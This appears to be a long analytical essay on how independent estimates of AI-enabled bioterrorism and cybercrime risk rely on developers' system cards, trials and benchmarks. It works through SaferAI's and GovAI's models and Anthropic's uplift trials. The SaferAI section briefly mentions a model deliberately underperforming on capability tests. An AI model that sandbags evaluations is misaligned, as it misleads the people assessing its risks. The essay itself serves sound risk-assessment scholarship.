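# How outside estimates of AI misuse risk depend on developers' own evidence

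## Outside estimates and the evidence available to them

Outside estimates of how much advanced AI raises the risk of biological attack and of cybercrime come from people who do not work for the companies that train and release the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies, called developers here, publish their own findings on the same dangers. The outside estimates and the developers' findings often support similar conclusions, but whether that agreement counts as confirmation depends on where the outside estimates come from. Many of them use results that developers published, tests that developers also run, or experts who have read the same documents.

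In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio built from hard troubleshooting questions about laboratory work. Most respondents expected no model to do this until after 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio then ran the test on OpenAI's model o3, it already matched the top team.

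Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) followed a few months later. The company reported that, within a year, its Claude models had gone from trailing world-class experts on the same virology test to comfortably beating them. Anthropic had already applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

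The institute's forecast is conditional. Outsiders judged that a model this good at virology would make an epidemic five times as likely, and Anthropic reported that its model is this good, so the two do not independently confirm the risk. Both rely on the assumption that a model that answers virology questions well can also help an amateur produce a virus, and neither had much evidence for it. Anthropic had run a trial in which people took up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with an unsafeguarded Claude scored far higher than those with only the internet. But a written plan is still a long way from a virus, and the company's one laboratory pilot, with eight participants, found no sign that Claude helped. If the virology test is a poor guide to what happens in the lab, the 1.5% estimate is too high and Anthropic's concern is overdone. Together, the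 forecast and the report support only the narrower conclusion that by 2025, models from two different companies had passed an expert mark on one demanding test.

### Who makes the estimates, and what developers publish

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, has used modeling instead. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) presents a model of attacks by lone individuals in which certain AI capabilities raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%. SaferAI has worked mostly on cybercrime. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's general method, which uses six steps to turn test scores into estimates of yearly damage in dollars.

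Some outside bodies assess AI tools or propose safeguards rather than forecast attacks. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that the American research organisation made with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It covers 57 specialised biological AI tools, 13 of which received a "Red" rating for high concern. In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy of nine layered safeguards against AI-enabled biological attack. According to Alsumaria's *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report, 272 researchers in a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland gave a 12% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe, meaning more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2030. This 12% is not comparable with the 1.5% above because the two estimates cover different periods, kinds of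 event and sizes of harm.

Developers publish two main kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card is a report released with a model that includes the results of its safety tests. Usage of the term varies a little. For example, *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) counts 22 system cards from Meta, many of them about the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. A safety framework is a developer's policy naming the capability levels that trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic observed in 2025 that every frontier developer's framework mentions biological risk. But Murray and colleagues point out that the frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how much risk results. Outside estimates exist largely to fill that gap, because ministers and insurers want to know what the test scores in a system card mean for the chance of an attack.

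How much developers disclose also varies widely. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published evaluations of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. As of June 2025, they found ten biological risk evaluations for Claude Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and, as far as they could tell, none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. An outside analyst relying on these publications will know most about the models of whichever company publishes most, and those may not be the most dangerous models.

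### How an estimate is put together

SaferAI's procedure is the most explicit of these. It starts from baseline risk, the estimated risk without help from AI, such as how often a criminal gang breaks into hospital networks using only the tools it had before language models. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey uses the word more loosely. Its "baseline" of 0.3% is an unconditional forecast for 2028, so it includes whatever help from AI the respondents already expected by then.

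Uplift, which adds to the baseline risk, is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they had before. If 5 in 100 novices finish a set of laboratory tasks with the internet alone, and 25 in 100 finish with a model as well, the uplift is fivefold. Parry, Williams and colleagues put this hypothetical to a panel of forecasters and experts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The panel's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. Skill is only one of several obstacles to causing an outbreak, and the panel judged that a fivefold gain in skill would only roughly double the risk.

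Analysts rarely have uplift figures, so they infer the effect of AI from something easier to measure. They usually use AI models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks such as the Virology Capabilities Test. A benchmark score becomes a risk indicator when a risk model derives its other inputs from it. In SaferAI's method, the indicator is the hardest benchmark task that an AI model can solve more than 90% of the time.

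No formula leads from such a task to the success of a real attack, and here SaferAI turns to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting probability judgements from specialists. A typical question runs: if this is the hardest coding task the model can do, how likely is it that a crime group with full access to the model could write this piece of malware? The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and revise them, and the analysts combine the revised figures. These then go into a product:

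expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected harm quadruples. SaferAI runs the calculation many times with values drawn from the experts' ranges, which gives a spread of outcomes instead of a single number.

Outside estimates of AI misuse risk are often conditional. They give the risk if AI reaches a stated capability, without claiming that it has. The 1.5% from the Forecasting Research Institute and the 1.0% from GovAI are both conditional estimates. To apply them to the present, readers need to know whether AI has reached the stated capability, and they tend to rely on a developer for that.

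### Why outsiders have so little evidence of their own

Limited access is the most obvious obstacle to outside estimates. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that when outsiders test a released model, its safeguards hide what it could do without them, usage caps may prevent enough runs for a statistically sound result, and the findings come too late to affect the release. Anthropic removes the safeguards before measuring how well Claude helps people plan an attack, whereas an outsider testing the public product would mostly be measuring refusals.

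Some outsiders get early access to models but have little time to test them. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. Models with published weights avoid many of these constraints because anyone can run and modify them.

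Few research groups can run a laboratory trial with people even once, let alone for each new model. The nonprofit Active Site's 2025 trial with 153 novices took eight weeks and required laboratory materials and versions of some models without their biosecurity safeguards. Murray and colleagues build on benchmarks instead, partly because the results of such trials soon go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* announced a large laboratory study that the Forum, the developers' industry body, is funding with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Anthropic describes itself as a co-sponsor. Developers therefore help decide which human trials happen, though this is no reason to distrust the study.

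Analysts also can't learn much from counting attacks. As Righetti notes, bioterrorism has been very rare, so analysts can use the record to set a rough upper limit on past risk but can hardly detect a change in it. Cybercrime is common, but Murray and colleagues judge that incident reports tracing attacks to AI are still too few for solid statistics. Reports about older models may also be of little use for assessing newer ones.

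Outsiders read what developers publish, which often lacks the detail they need. Ho and Berg cite the system card of Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic expressed its danger threshold for the planning trial as a multiple of the score people achieved with the internet alone, which was 25%. A fivefold gain would mean a score of 125%, and the card did not give the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than "take what the labs say on trust". The problem persists with newer models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from 2026, found that Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological weapons rested mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts worked with the model. A reviewer can read an account of such exercises but cannot repeat them.

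Outsiders still have some evidence of their own. By mid-2025 RAND had tested more than 30 language models across several analyses, and the UK institute had assessed five in May 2024. Ho and Berg add, however, that third-party tests were less frequent than the developers' own and that the models tested were sometimes not named. RAND has also run experiments on whether AI agents can choose and operate biological software.

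### Dependence, circularity, bias and conflict of interest

Suppose two newspapers report that a warehouse fire broke out at nine in the evening. The reporters have never met, but each interviewed the night watchman and accurately printed the time he gave. If his watch was wrong, both papers are wrong, even though nobody lied or was careless. The two reports are dependent, meaning that an error in one makes the same error in the other more likely. The second report makes it less likely that the first reporter misheard, but otherwise adds little evidence about the time, even if a reader who sees both papers feels twice as sure.

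Dependence is circular only when a claim is supported by a source that itself rests on that claim. Suppose the watchman was unsure of the time until he read "nine o'clock" in Monday's paper, and on Tuesday the paper reports that he has confirmed its account. His confirmation adds no evidence, because he got the time from the paper. An AI risk estimate would be circular in this sense if a developer cited an outside figure as support for the same test result from which the outsiders had derived it. Ordinary dependence is much more common, and it comes in degrees.

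Bias is a tendency to err in one direction, as a watch does when it always runs ten minutes slow. Two sources can depend on each other without being biased. Two biased sources can also agree because they made similar errors separately, and their agreement is then misleading for a reason other than dependence.

Developers have a conflict of interest because they decide whether their own models are safe enough to sell. Readers are right to examine their evidence more closely for this reason, though it may still be accurate. Ho and Berg point out that a company could gain from testing too little or understating risks, since a worrying result brings extra safeguards and delay. A company could also gain from exaggerating how capable its models are, so the conflict of interest alone does not show whether its reports would overstate or understate the risk.

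Remedies for conflicts of interest do little about outside analysts' dependence on developers' evidence. RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* includes a statement that the organisation screens its studies for conflicts of interest and discloses their funding. Those rules are sensible, but an analyst with no stake in Anthropic or OpenAI can still take a wrong number from a system card and carry the error into their own estimate. The remedy for that is to record where each number first came from.

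Developers' evidence reaches outside estimates by three routes. The first is the reuse of published results. Ho and Berg read Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4 and largely agreed that the stricter safeguards were justified, which is a useful check on the company's reasoning but adds no new measurement of the model. The second is the use of the same tests and danger thresholds. The two findings on the virology test are connected in this way, even though a third organisation wrote the test. The third is through people, because the experts behind a figure may have formed their views by reading the same system cards and talking to one another. Outside estimates also have people in common. Luca Righetti, who built GovAI's model, is the second author of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind the Forecasting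 Research Institute's figures. The institute also helped him run the survey in which experts and forecasters reviewed his own estimate.

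## Which parts of an estimate rest on developers' evidence

Developers do not hand outside analysts a finished estimate. Their evidence goes into some of the numbers that an analyst multiplies together, while other numbers come from degree statistics, terrorism databases or the history of pandemics. SaferAI and GovAI both use versions of one general formula:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

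SaferAI's longer formula is the same, except that it splits the number of attempts into attackers and attempts per attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 10 attempts a year against some kind of target, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $1 million a year. An analyst who trusts an inflated test result and raises the chance of success to 4% will report $2 million. Good data on attempts and costs doesn't reduce that error, so a reader who wants to know how far an estimate depends on developers has to check each factor separately.

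### Where developers can enter SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues build an estimate in six steps, and developers' evidence can enter at some of them much more easily than at others.

| Step | What the analysts do | Can developers' evidence enter? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define scenarios | Choose combinations of attacker, target and type of attack | Yes, through developers' reports of how attackers use AI |
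| 2. Build the risk model | Break each scenario into attackers, attempts, stages of the attack and damage | Hardly, since this step sets the structure and not the values |
| 3. Estimate the baseline | Put a value on every factor without AI, from incident records and case studies | Little |
| 4. Choose risk indicators | Pick benchmarks to represent what AI can do | Yes, through the choice of benchmark and the scores that guide it |
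| 5. Estimate uplift | Ask experts how each factor would change if AI could solve a given task | Yes, through what the experts have read |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Run simulations across all the factors | No new evidence enters |

Developers' evidence influences the first step of SaferAI's estimate, choosing which attacks to model, although it supplies no numbers at that stage. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and attack types yield 560 combinations, which the team narrows down by considering past attacks, plausibility and where language models would help most. Its attack types start from work by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind group that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. SaferAI also cites an Anthropic report on an AI-run espionage campaign as a reason for starting with cybercrime.

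The baseline is easier to check, since it leaves out AI and analysts of cybercrime have plenty of older records to work from. In a small test of their review process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, but it is some evidence that a reviewer would notice a wrong baseline figure.

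In the fifth step, experts make their judgements for about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty, and joining their answers gives a curve that relates capability to risk. They can draw this curve before anyone has tested a particular AI model, though their general beliefs about AI may still come from developers. A single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also tried using language models as substitutes. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write profiles of imaginary cybersecurity experts, then had a language model give estimates in the role of five of them. These estimates closely followed those of one of two human expert groups. But a language model's training data may include developers' publications, so this agreement is weaker support than a fresh panel of people would provide.

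The six steps give SaferAI a curve relating benchmark scores to risk. To estimate the risk from a particular AI model, someone still has to look up its benchmark score and read the risk off the curve, and that score may well come from the model's developer. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume accurate test scores. They worry most about scores that are too low, either because the testers did not bring out the model's full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed. Such an error would be "a massive common cause of underestimation of the risk" across all their risk models, and they expect the probability of this error to matter more than any other parameter.

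Suppose an attack has three stages, and a low benchmark score leads analysts to estimate a 50% chance of passing each one when the real chance is 60%. Multiplying the three gives a 12.5% chance that the whole attack succeeds, but the true figure is 21.6%. The errors compound instead of cancelling because all three estimates are too low. Running the simulation more times doesn't help, because every run uses the same estimates.

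### The six inputs of GovAI's model

Righetti's model covers a much narrower danger, in which an individual or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, releases a virus that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He starts with the number of people who have the education and money to try. He multiplies that by the chance that they could make the virus, and then by the chance that they could overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, to get the number of capable people. He uses three more factors to convert that number into expected deaths.

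He divides people into three groups: those with doctorates in laboratory biology, those with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. Where the table gives three figures, they follow that order.

| Input | Baseline | With the assumed AI help | Main kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the education and money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Unchanged | Population counts |
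| Chance of making the virus in a laboratory | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Forecasts and earlier expert estimates |
| Chance of overcoming obstacles outside it | 67% / 26% / 26% | Unchanged | Historical cases and reference classes |
| Chance that a capable person tries in a given year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 in a million | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 in a million | Historical cases and reference classes |
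| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | Unchanged | Interviews |
| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | Unchanged | Past pandemics |

The population counts are the best-supported part of the estimate. Righetti used American figures for degrees awarded each year to count working-age graduates, removed those who could not afford equipment costing between $10,000 and $100,000, and scaled the result to the world. The death toll also rests on a long record of natural pandemics, which are a reasonable guide to how bad a deliberate one might be.

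For the obstacles outside the laboratory, he relied mostly on reference classes, which are sets of similar events whose known frequency is used to estimate an unknown one. A database of attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons lists 48 attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents, of which 10 succeeded. He also looked at heists and presidential assassination plots. The results table labels this row as the share of people "caught or otherwise stopped", but the detailed working treats almost the same figures as success rates, and the totals only make sense if they are success rates. His text also gives 50% for STEM graduates, while the tables give 26%.

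The rate at which people try is much less certain. Righetti counted roughly two cases in 30 years of STEM graduates who might have pursued an epidemic weapon if they could, and compared this with assassination attempts on American presidents. He also had survey forecasts, but he thought some were unreasonably high and used them only as an upper limit.

In Righetti's main discussion of the six inputs, only one developer's test result bears on a value, the chance of laboratory success. Twelve experts in an earlier study had given novices a 0–5% chance of making a virus and highly skilled individuals 55–75%. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 1% for STEM graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti settled on 1% and 20%. One of the arguments he weighed drew on the developer's result, which came from the system card of OpenAI's model o1. AI had done well on questions that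 virologists wrote and thought would be obscure to anyone outside the field, which suggested to him that the knowledge was not so obscure.

With these inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker is 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%). With the assumed AI help, it rises to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). The pool of capable people grows from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold because most newcomers belong to groups less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti values the increase at about $100 billion a year, which he compares with the level of severe harm in OpenAI's safety framework.

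Multiplying the table entries gives about 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the reported results. But 0.15% of 2.5 million deaths is 3,750, while the reported figure is 2,000. This is probably because Righetti reported medians from 100,000 simulations, whereas the 2.5 million looks like an average. He models deaths with a lognormal distribution whose 90% range is 100,000 to 10 million. Its median is 1 million, but its long tail of very large epidemics raises the average to more than twice that.

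Another discrepancy is harder to resolve. Righetti's summary of the same work on GovAI's website gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Those percentages match the median answers of the report's eleven reviewers, so the summary may use their figures instead of his. But it also gives about 10,000 deaths a year and $120 billion in damage, which match neither his results nor theirs, and he does not explain the difference. The full report is the better source because it shows the working.

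### What the 1.0% assumes, and what it leaves open

The 1.0% estimate is conditional, and Righetti defines the condition through two hypothetical trials. In one, STEM graduates spend three months in a laboratory trying to produce an influenza virus, and AI raises the share who succeed by 10 percentage points. In the other, graduates spend two weeks designing an attack with AI, and judges with a national security background give the plans an average score of 7 out of 9.

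Righetti's conditional estimate of 1.0% does not depend on test results from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it can be sound even if nobody runs these trials. Similarly, an engineer can work out how many homes a burst dam would flood without knowing whether the dam has a crack. A badly flawed system card would not change how reliable the estimate is.

It does need a good deal of judgement, though, and more than the description of the trials suggests. Besides raising the STEM graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, Righetti doubled the rate for biology PhDs and raised it tenfold for the general public. He also doubled the share of graduates and other people who would try, because he thought an easier attack would tempt more of them. The attack plans change nothing in the table, because he assumed that AI's help with planning would roughly offset the lower ability of the extra people who reached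 that stage. Based on the table's rounded entries, the change for STEM graduates alone raises the risk from 0.16% to about 0.47%, and the other changes raise it to 1.1%. So only about a third of the increase comes directly from the laboratory result that defines the condition, and the rest would still depend on his assumptions even if a real trial produced exactly the 10-point gain.

Dependence on developers begins when someone claims that the condition has been met, or probably has. Let q be the probability that it holds for the AI models people can use now. If it holds, the risk is 1.0%, and if not, the risk is 0.15%. Weighting the two gives

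risk = 0.15% × (1 − q) + 1.0% × q = 0.15% + 0.85% × q

Two analysts could accept every input in Righetti's model and disagree only about q, the probability that today's AI meets his condition. To use invented values, one analyst reads an alarming system card and sets q at 0.8, which gives a risk of 0.83%. The other gives the card little weight and sets q at 0.1, which gives 0.24%.

An analyst doesn't have to get q from a developer. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio could test o3 themselves because a written virology test is cheap to run on a released model. But Righetti's condition concerns what people achieve in a laboratory, so an analyst who has only test scores must also judge how well those scores predict practical success.

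The formula for q is a rough guide. It treats the condition as either met or unmet, but a real AI model might raise laboratory success by 4 points instead of 10. It also combines medians, 0.15% and 1.0%, where it should combine averages. The 1.0% is the risk without further safeguards, so a high q does not mean that a well-guarded model would raise the risk by the full amount.

How much q matters also depends on the question. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.8 multiplies the risk by about three and a half, while the 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, a nearly ninetyfold spread. Someone who learned q exactly, from a source with no link to any developer, would still be very unsure of the risk, largely because nobody knows how many capable people would try. But for a government deciding whether AI has already made an attack more likely, q matters most, and it is also the part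 of the estimate most likely to rest on a developer's test result.

### Tracing each number to its source

To measure how much an estimate depends on developers' evidence, an analyst can list every input and trace each one back to whoever made the original measurement or judgement. The analyst then replaces the inputs that came from a developer with the best values the remaining evidence supports, recalculates, and publishes both results. Replacement values are necessary because an estimate that multiplies its inputs can't be calculated with one missing, and setting that input to zero would wrongly reduce the whole risk to zero.

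Righetti's baseline draws on the o1 result, but he does not record how far it moved his figures, so a reader can only test how much removing it could matter. Suppose that without it he would have halved the chance of laboratory success for STEM graduates and for the general public. That is probably a larger change than the o1 result could account for, since it was one argument among several. On the rounded entries, the baseline would fall from 0.16% to 0.14%. The drop is small because biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and the o1 result is weaker evidence about people who already have laboratory training. The conditional estimate would stay at about 1.1%, because the 10-point gain is an assumption and does not come from the card.

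The check gives a very different result for the analyst who set q at 0.8. If the system card was the main reason for that value and the remaining evidence supports only 0.1, the honest way to report the result is "0.83%, or 0.24% without developers' evidence". About 70% of the headline figure depends on the card. The card may still be right, but reporting both figures lets readers see that the 0.83% offers little independent support for what the developer reported.

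An analyst using SaferAI's method can make the equivalent check by replacing a developer's benchmark score with an outside tester's and reading the risk off the curve again. If the two scores agree, the analyst has ruled out a simple mistake in the developer's testing. The benchmark could still be a poor guide to real attacks, in which case both scores would skew the estimate in the same direction.

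The origin of evidence also matters when the source isn't a developer. Righetti compared his estimate of pandemic deaths with survey forecasts, but the respondents had apparently been given historical estimates before they answered. He therefore treated their answers as a check on his figure, not as independent evidence.

Outsiders cannot trace every input to its source. The number of potential attackers was one of the best-documented inputs, but Righetti checked it against a private report. The 20% chance that a release starts an epidemic draws heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the details because they are sensitive. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can trace the number only to the interviews. If some of those experts had formed their views by reading system cards, tracing the estimate's sources would not reveal it.

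## Reuse of results that developers published

Analysts making an outside estimate can take a developer's result directly from a system card, as Righetti did with OpenAI's o1 result. They can also take it from a literature review, and may then never read the card. Anthropic's biology trials are good examples to trace through literature reviews because the company has published several of them in some detail.

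### From a trial to a risk estimate

For its system card on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had people with PhD-level expertise write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group had only the internet, and the other had Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring rubric. Anthropic left the group sizes out of that card, but a later one lists 10 people using Claude and 11 in the control group.

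People with Claude scored 0.668 on average, which Anthropic reported as 1.97 times the control group's score, so the control group scored about 0.34. The rubric also lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the procedure, and the protocols written with Claude averaged 5.8 of them. Anthropic had said in advance that a score more than 2 times the control group's, or an average below 4.5 critical failures, would be an important signal of growing capability. Opus 4.5 reached neither threshold, though it came very close on the score.

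A literature review from mid-2026 correctly repeats the figure of 1.97 but omits the group sizes, the critical failures and the threshold of 2 that the result nearly reached. Someone who reads only the review learns that Claude almost doubled experts' performance on a virus reconstruction task, but has to infer from a table that nobody in the trial handled a virus.

The 1.97-fold increase in Anthropic's trial was in marks for a written protocol, and Anthropic warned in the card that these may correlate poorly with what people can do in practice. A risk analyst could misuse the figure to confirm Righetti's conditional estimate, which doubles the chance that a biology PhD can make a virus in the laboratory, from 20% to 40%. Multiplying 20% by 1.97 gives 39%, but this is close to Righetti's 40% only by coincidence.

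The 1.97 was also out of date by the time the reviewer used it. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the Opus 4.5 group's average from 0.668 to 0.61 and its critical failures from 5.8 to 5.6, with no explanation beside the new figures. If the control group's score stayed at 0.34, the ratio would be 1.8. Anthropic did not restate the ratio in that card, so an outsider can't tell whether the control score changed too.

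Comparing the ratios across models is also risky, because the deadlines differed. The average score with Claude rose by a third between the trials of Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, but its ratio to the control group's average rose only from 1.82 to 1.97. Anthropic had extended the deadline from two days to four for both groups, which helped the control group too. With Opus 4.6 and a three-day deadline, participants did worse than those who had used Opus 4.5. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model yet, so the likelier explanations are the shorter deadline and chance, which has a large effect in groups of ten. A risk model that used each system card's score without adjustment would show the risk falling from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

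### The figures for Mythos Preview

The same reviewer reports that experts with Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.64, against 0.37 for people with the internet alone, in a sample of 33. These figures are harder to check because Anthropic gives only the critical failures in the text of the system card and shows the scores in a chart. *Section 2*, an online summary of that part of the card, puts the control group's score at 0.27. The two control scores may come from different groups, since the trial had a control group of six and Anthropic also included the earlier Opus 4.5 trial for comparison, which had a control group of 11. The difference matters because 0.64 is 1.7 times 0.37 but 2.4 times 0.27.

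The sample of 33 is also misleading because the comparison between Mythos Preview and the internet involves only 18 people, 12 who used Mythos Preview and six in the control group. The other 15 consist of ten people who used Opus 4.6 and five runs in which the model worked without a human participant. The reviewer's description also covers a second trial, in which ten biologists with PhDs used the model to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Anthropic describes no control group for that trial, so it can't show how much the model added.

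The table compares the main trials from Anthropic's cards. Its last column gives the result that the company said it would treat as notable.

| Trial | People | Time allowed | Result with Claude | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to acquire a bioweapon, Opus 4 | 8–10 per group | 2 days | 63%, or 2.53 times the control score | 2.8 times |
| Virus protocol, Opus 4.5 | 10 with Claude, 11 without | 4 days | 1.97 times the control score; 5.8 critical failures, later given as 5.6 | Over 2 times, or under 4.5 failures |
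| Creative biology, Opus 4.6 | 20 in total | 20 hours over 3 days | About 2 times the control score | A significant gain, with some full successes |
| Virus protocol, Opus 4.6 | 10 with Claude | 3 days | 6.6 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |
| Virus protocol, Mythos Preview | 12 with Claude, 6 without | 16 hours over 3 days | 4.3 critical failures | Under 1.8 failures |

### What an outsider takes on with the number

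Anyone who reuses a trial result also accepts the developer's choice of endpoint, the outcome that the trial measures. Participants who used Mythos Preview scored higher, and Anthropic describes their protocols as significantly better than the control group's. But no participant in either group produced a complete protocol, and the best protocol written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. If the endpoint were the share of people who wrote a complete protocol, the trial would show no gain. Both endpoints are reasonable, since scores can show progress long before anyone succeeds and a count of complete protocols is closer to the input a risk model requires.

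The developer also sets the threshold for a notable result and can change it. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic lowered it from 4.5 critical failures to 1.8, citing further analysis and advice from experts. Opus 4.6 missed both thresholds, so the change did not affect its result, but Mythos Preview's 4.3 would have met the old one. The stricter threshold is sensible because one critical failure is probably enough to ruin the work. However, someone who copies only the conclusion that Mythos Preview fell short will not know that it depends on the revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) noticed a similar problem in companies' safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a justified revision from a weakened commitment.

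Anthropic has not published most of what a second analyst would want to recheck, including the full rubric, the protocols, and each participant's marks. It also doesn't explain in its cards how it assigned people to groups. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a protocol for rebuilding a dangerous virus, marked up with corrections, would help an attacker. Releasing individual scores with the biology removed would be much safer, and would let others calculate how easily chance could have produced the difference between the groups.

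An outside review that relies only on what a company chose to publish mostly tests whether the company's conclusion follows from that evidence. Working only from Anthropic's public evidence, MCNAIR agreed that Claude Mythos 5.1 probably cannot replace the expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. But its reviewers found weaknesses in the evidence. Only three experts had given feedback on the model's help with chemical weapons, and the reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on one design task.

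A reviewer who sees a developer's private evidence may reach a less favourable verdict. METR, a research group that tests AI models, received unpublished material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. The section concerned AI that automates research, so this conclusion doesn't apply to the biology trials.

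### How many of the trials come from developers

The mid-2026 reviewer counts 11 trials of whether AI helps people with biology. The table lists RAND's and OpenAI's trials twice each because their participants had different levels of experience, so the 11 entries cover nine separate studies. Developers ran four of the nine studies (Anthropic three and OpenAI one), which account for five of the 11 entries.

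The share of the evidence that comes from developers varies greatly with participants' experience. Outsiders ran both laboratory trials with novices, but all three of the table's entries for experts come from Anthropic and OpenAI. RAND's trial included some experts, though the reviewer lists it under less experienced groups, and it found little difference between people with and without AI. The reviewer's conclusion that AI helps experienced biologists therefore rests mostly on reports from two companies that sell AI.

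The list is also missing at least three of Anthropic's trials. One is the planning trial with Opus 4, in which participants scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. For novices, the reviewer relies on an earlier Anthropic post that described only mild help. The other two are the creative biology trial with Opus 4.6 and a small laboratory pilot that found no sign that Claude helped. Adding all three would bring the developers' share to seven of 12. The pilot would make AI look less helpful, and the other two would make it look more helpful.

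An older review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), has a similar mix of sources. It found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack, two of them by developers. The review team included employees of two developers, Cohere and Mistral. OpenAI's study was the largest of the four, with 50 biology PhDs and 50 students, and found no statistically significant gain. Anthropic reported a "minor uplift" for Claude 3 but did not give a sample size.

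Peppin and colleagues also list the outside firms that took part. Gryphon Scientific worked on three of the four studies, those by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic. Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024, and later marked the plans in Anthropic's Opus 4 trial and designed the trial for Opus 4.5. Few specialists do this work, so the overlap is not suspicious. But if Gryphon's staff misjudged which steps of an attack are hardest, that error could appear in RAND's results as well as the developers', even though RAND is independent of them.

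Cybercrime analysts depend on developers for a different kind of evidence, namely reports of how attackers have used AI. Anthropic reports in the Opus 4.5 card that it disrupted criminals who used AI for extortion. It also reports disrupting the espionage campaign that SaferAI cited, which it attributes to a state. Anthropic could examine its users' conversations with Claude, which outsiders generally can't do. An investigator at a hacked company might confirm the attack, but would find it much harder to establish how much of it Claude had done.

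### Unpublished results and copying errors

According to the mid-2026 reviewer, Meta disclosed in 2025 that it had run a trial with novices but gave no results. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of an outside comparison of seven developers, lists a trial for Anthropic but none for Meta or the other five. Outside reviewers can easily miss a trial when its results aren't published. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi complained that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentioned many tests without giving their results, and found several such cases in Anthropic's much longer card too.

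Missing results bias a review most when companies decide what to publish based on what they found. Suppose six companies test models that give no real help, and two of the trials show a gain by chance. If only those two companies publish, a reviewer will see uplift in every published trial. If companies instead hid worrying results, reviewers would underestimate uplift. Nobody outside Meta knows whether its missing trial would raise or lower the estimate, so an analyst can't correct for it with a simple adjustment.

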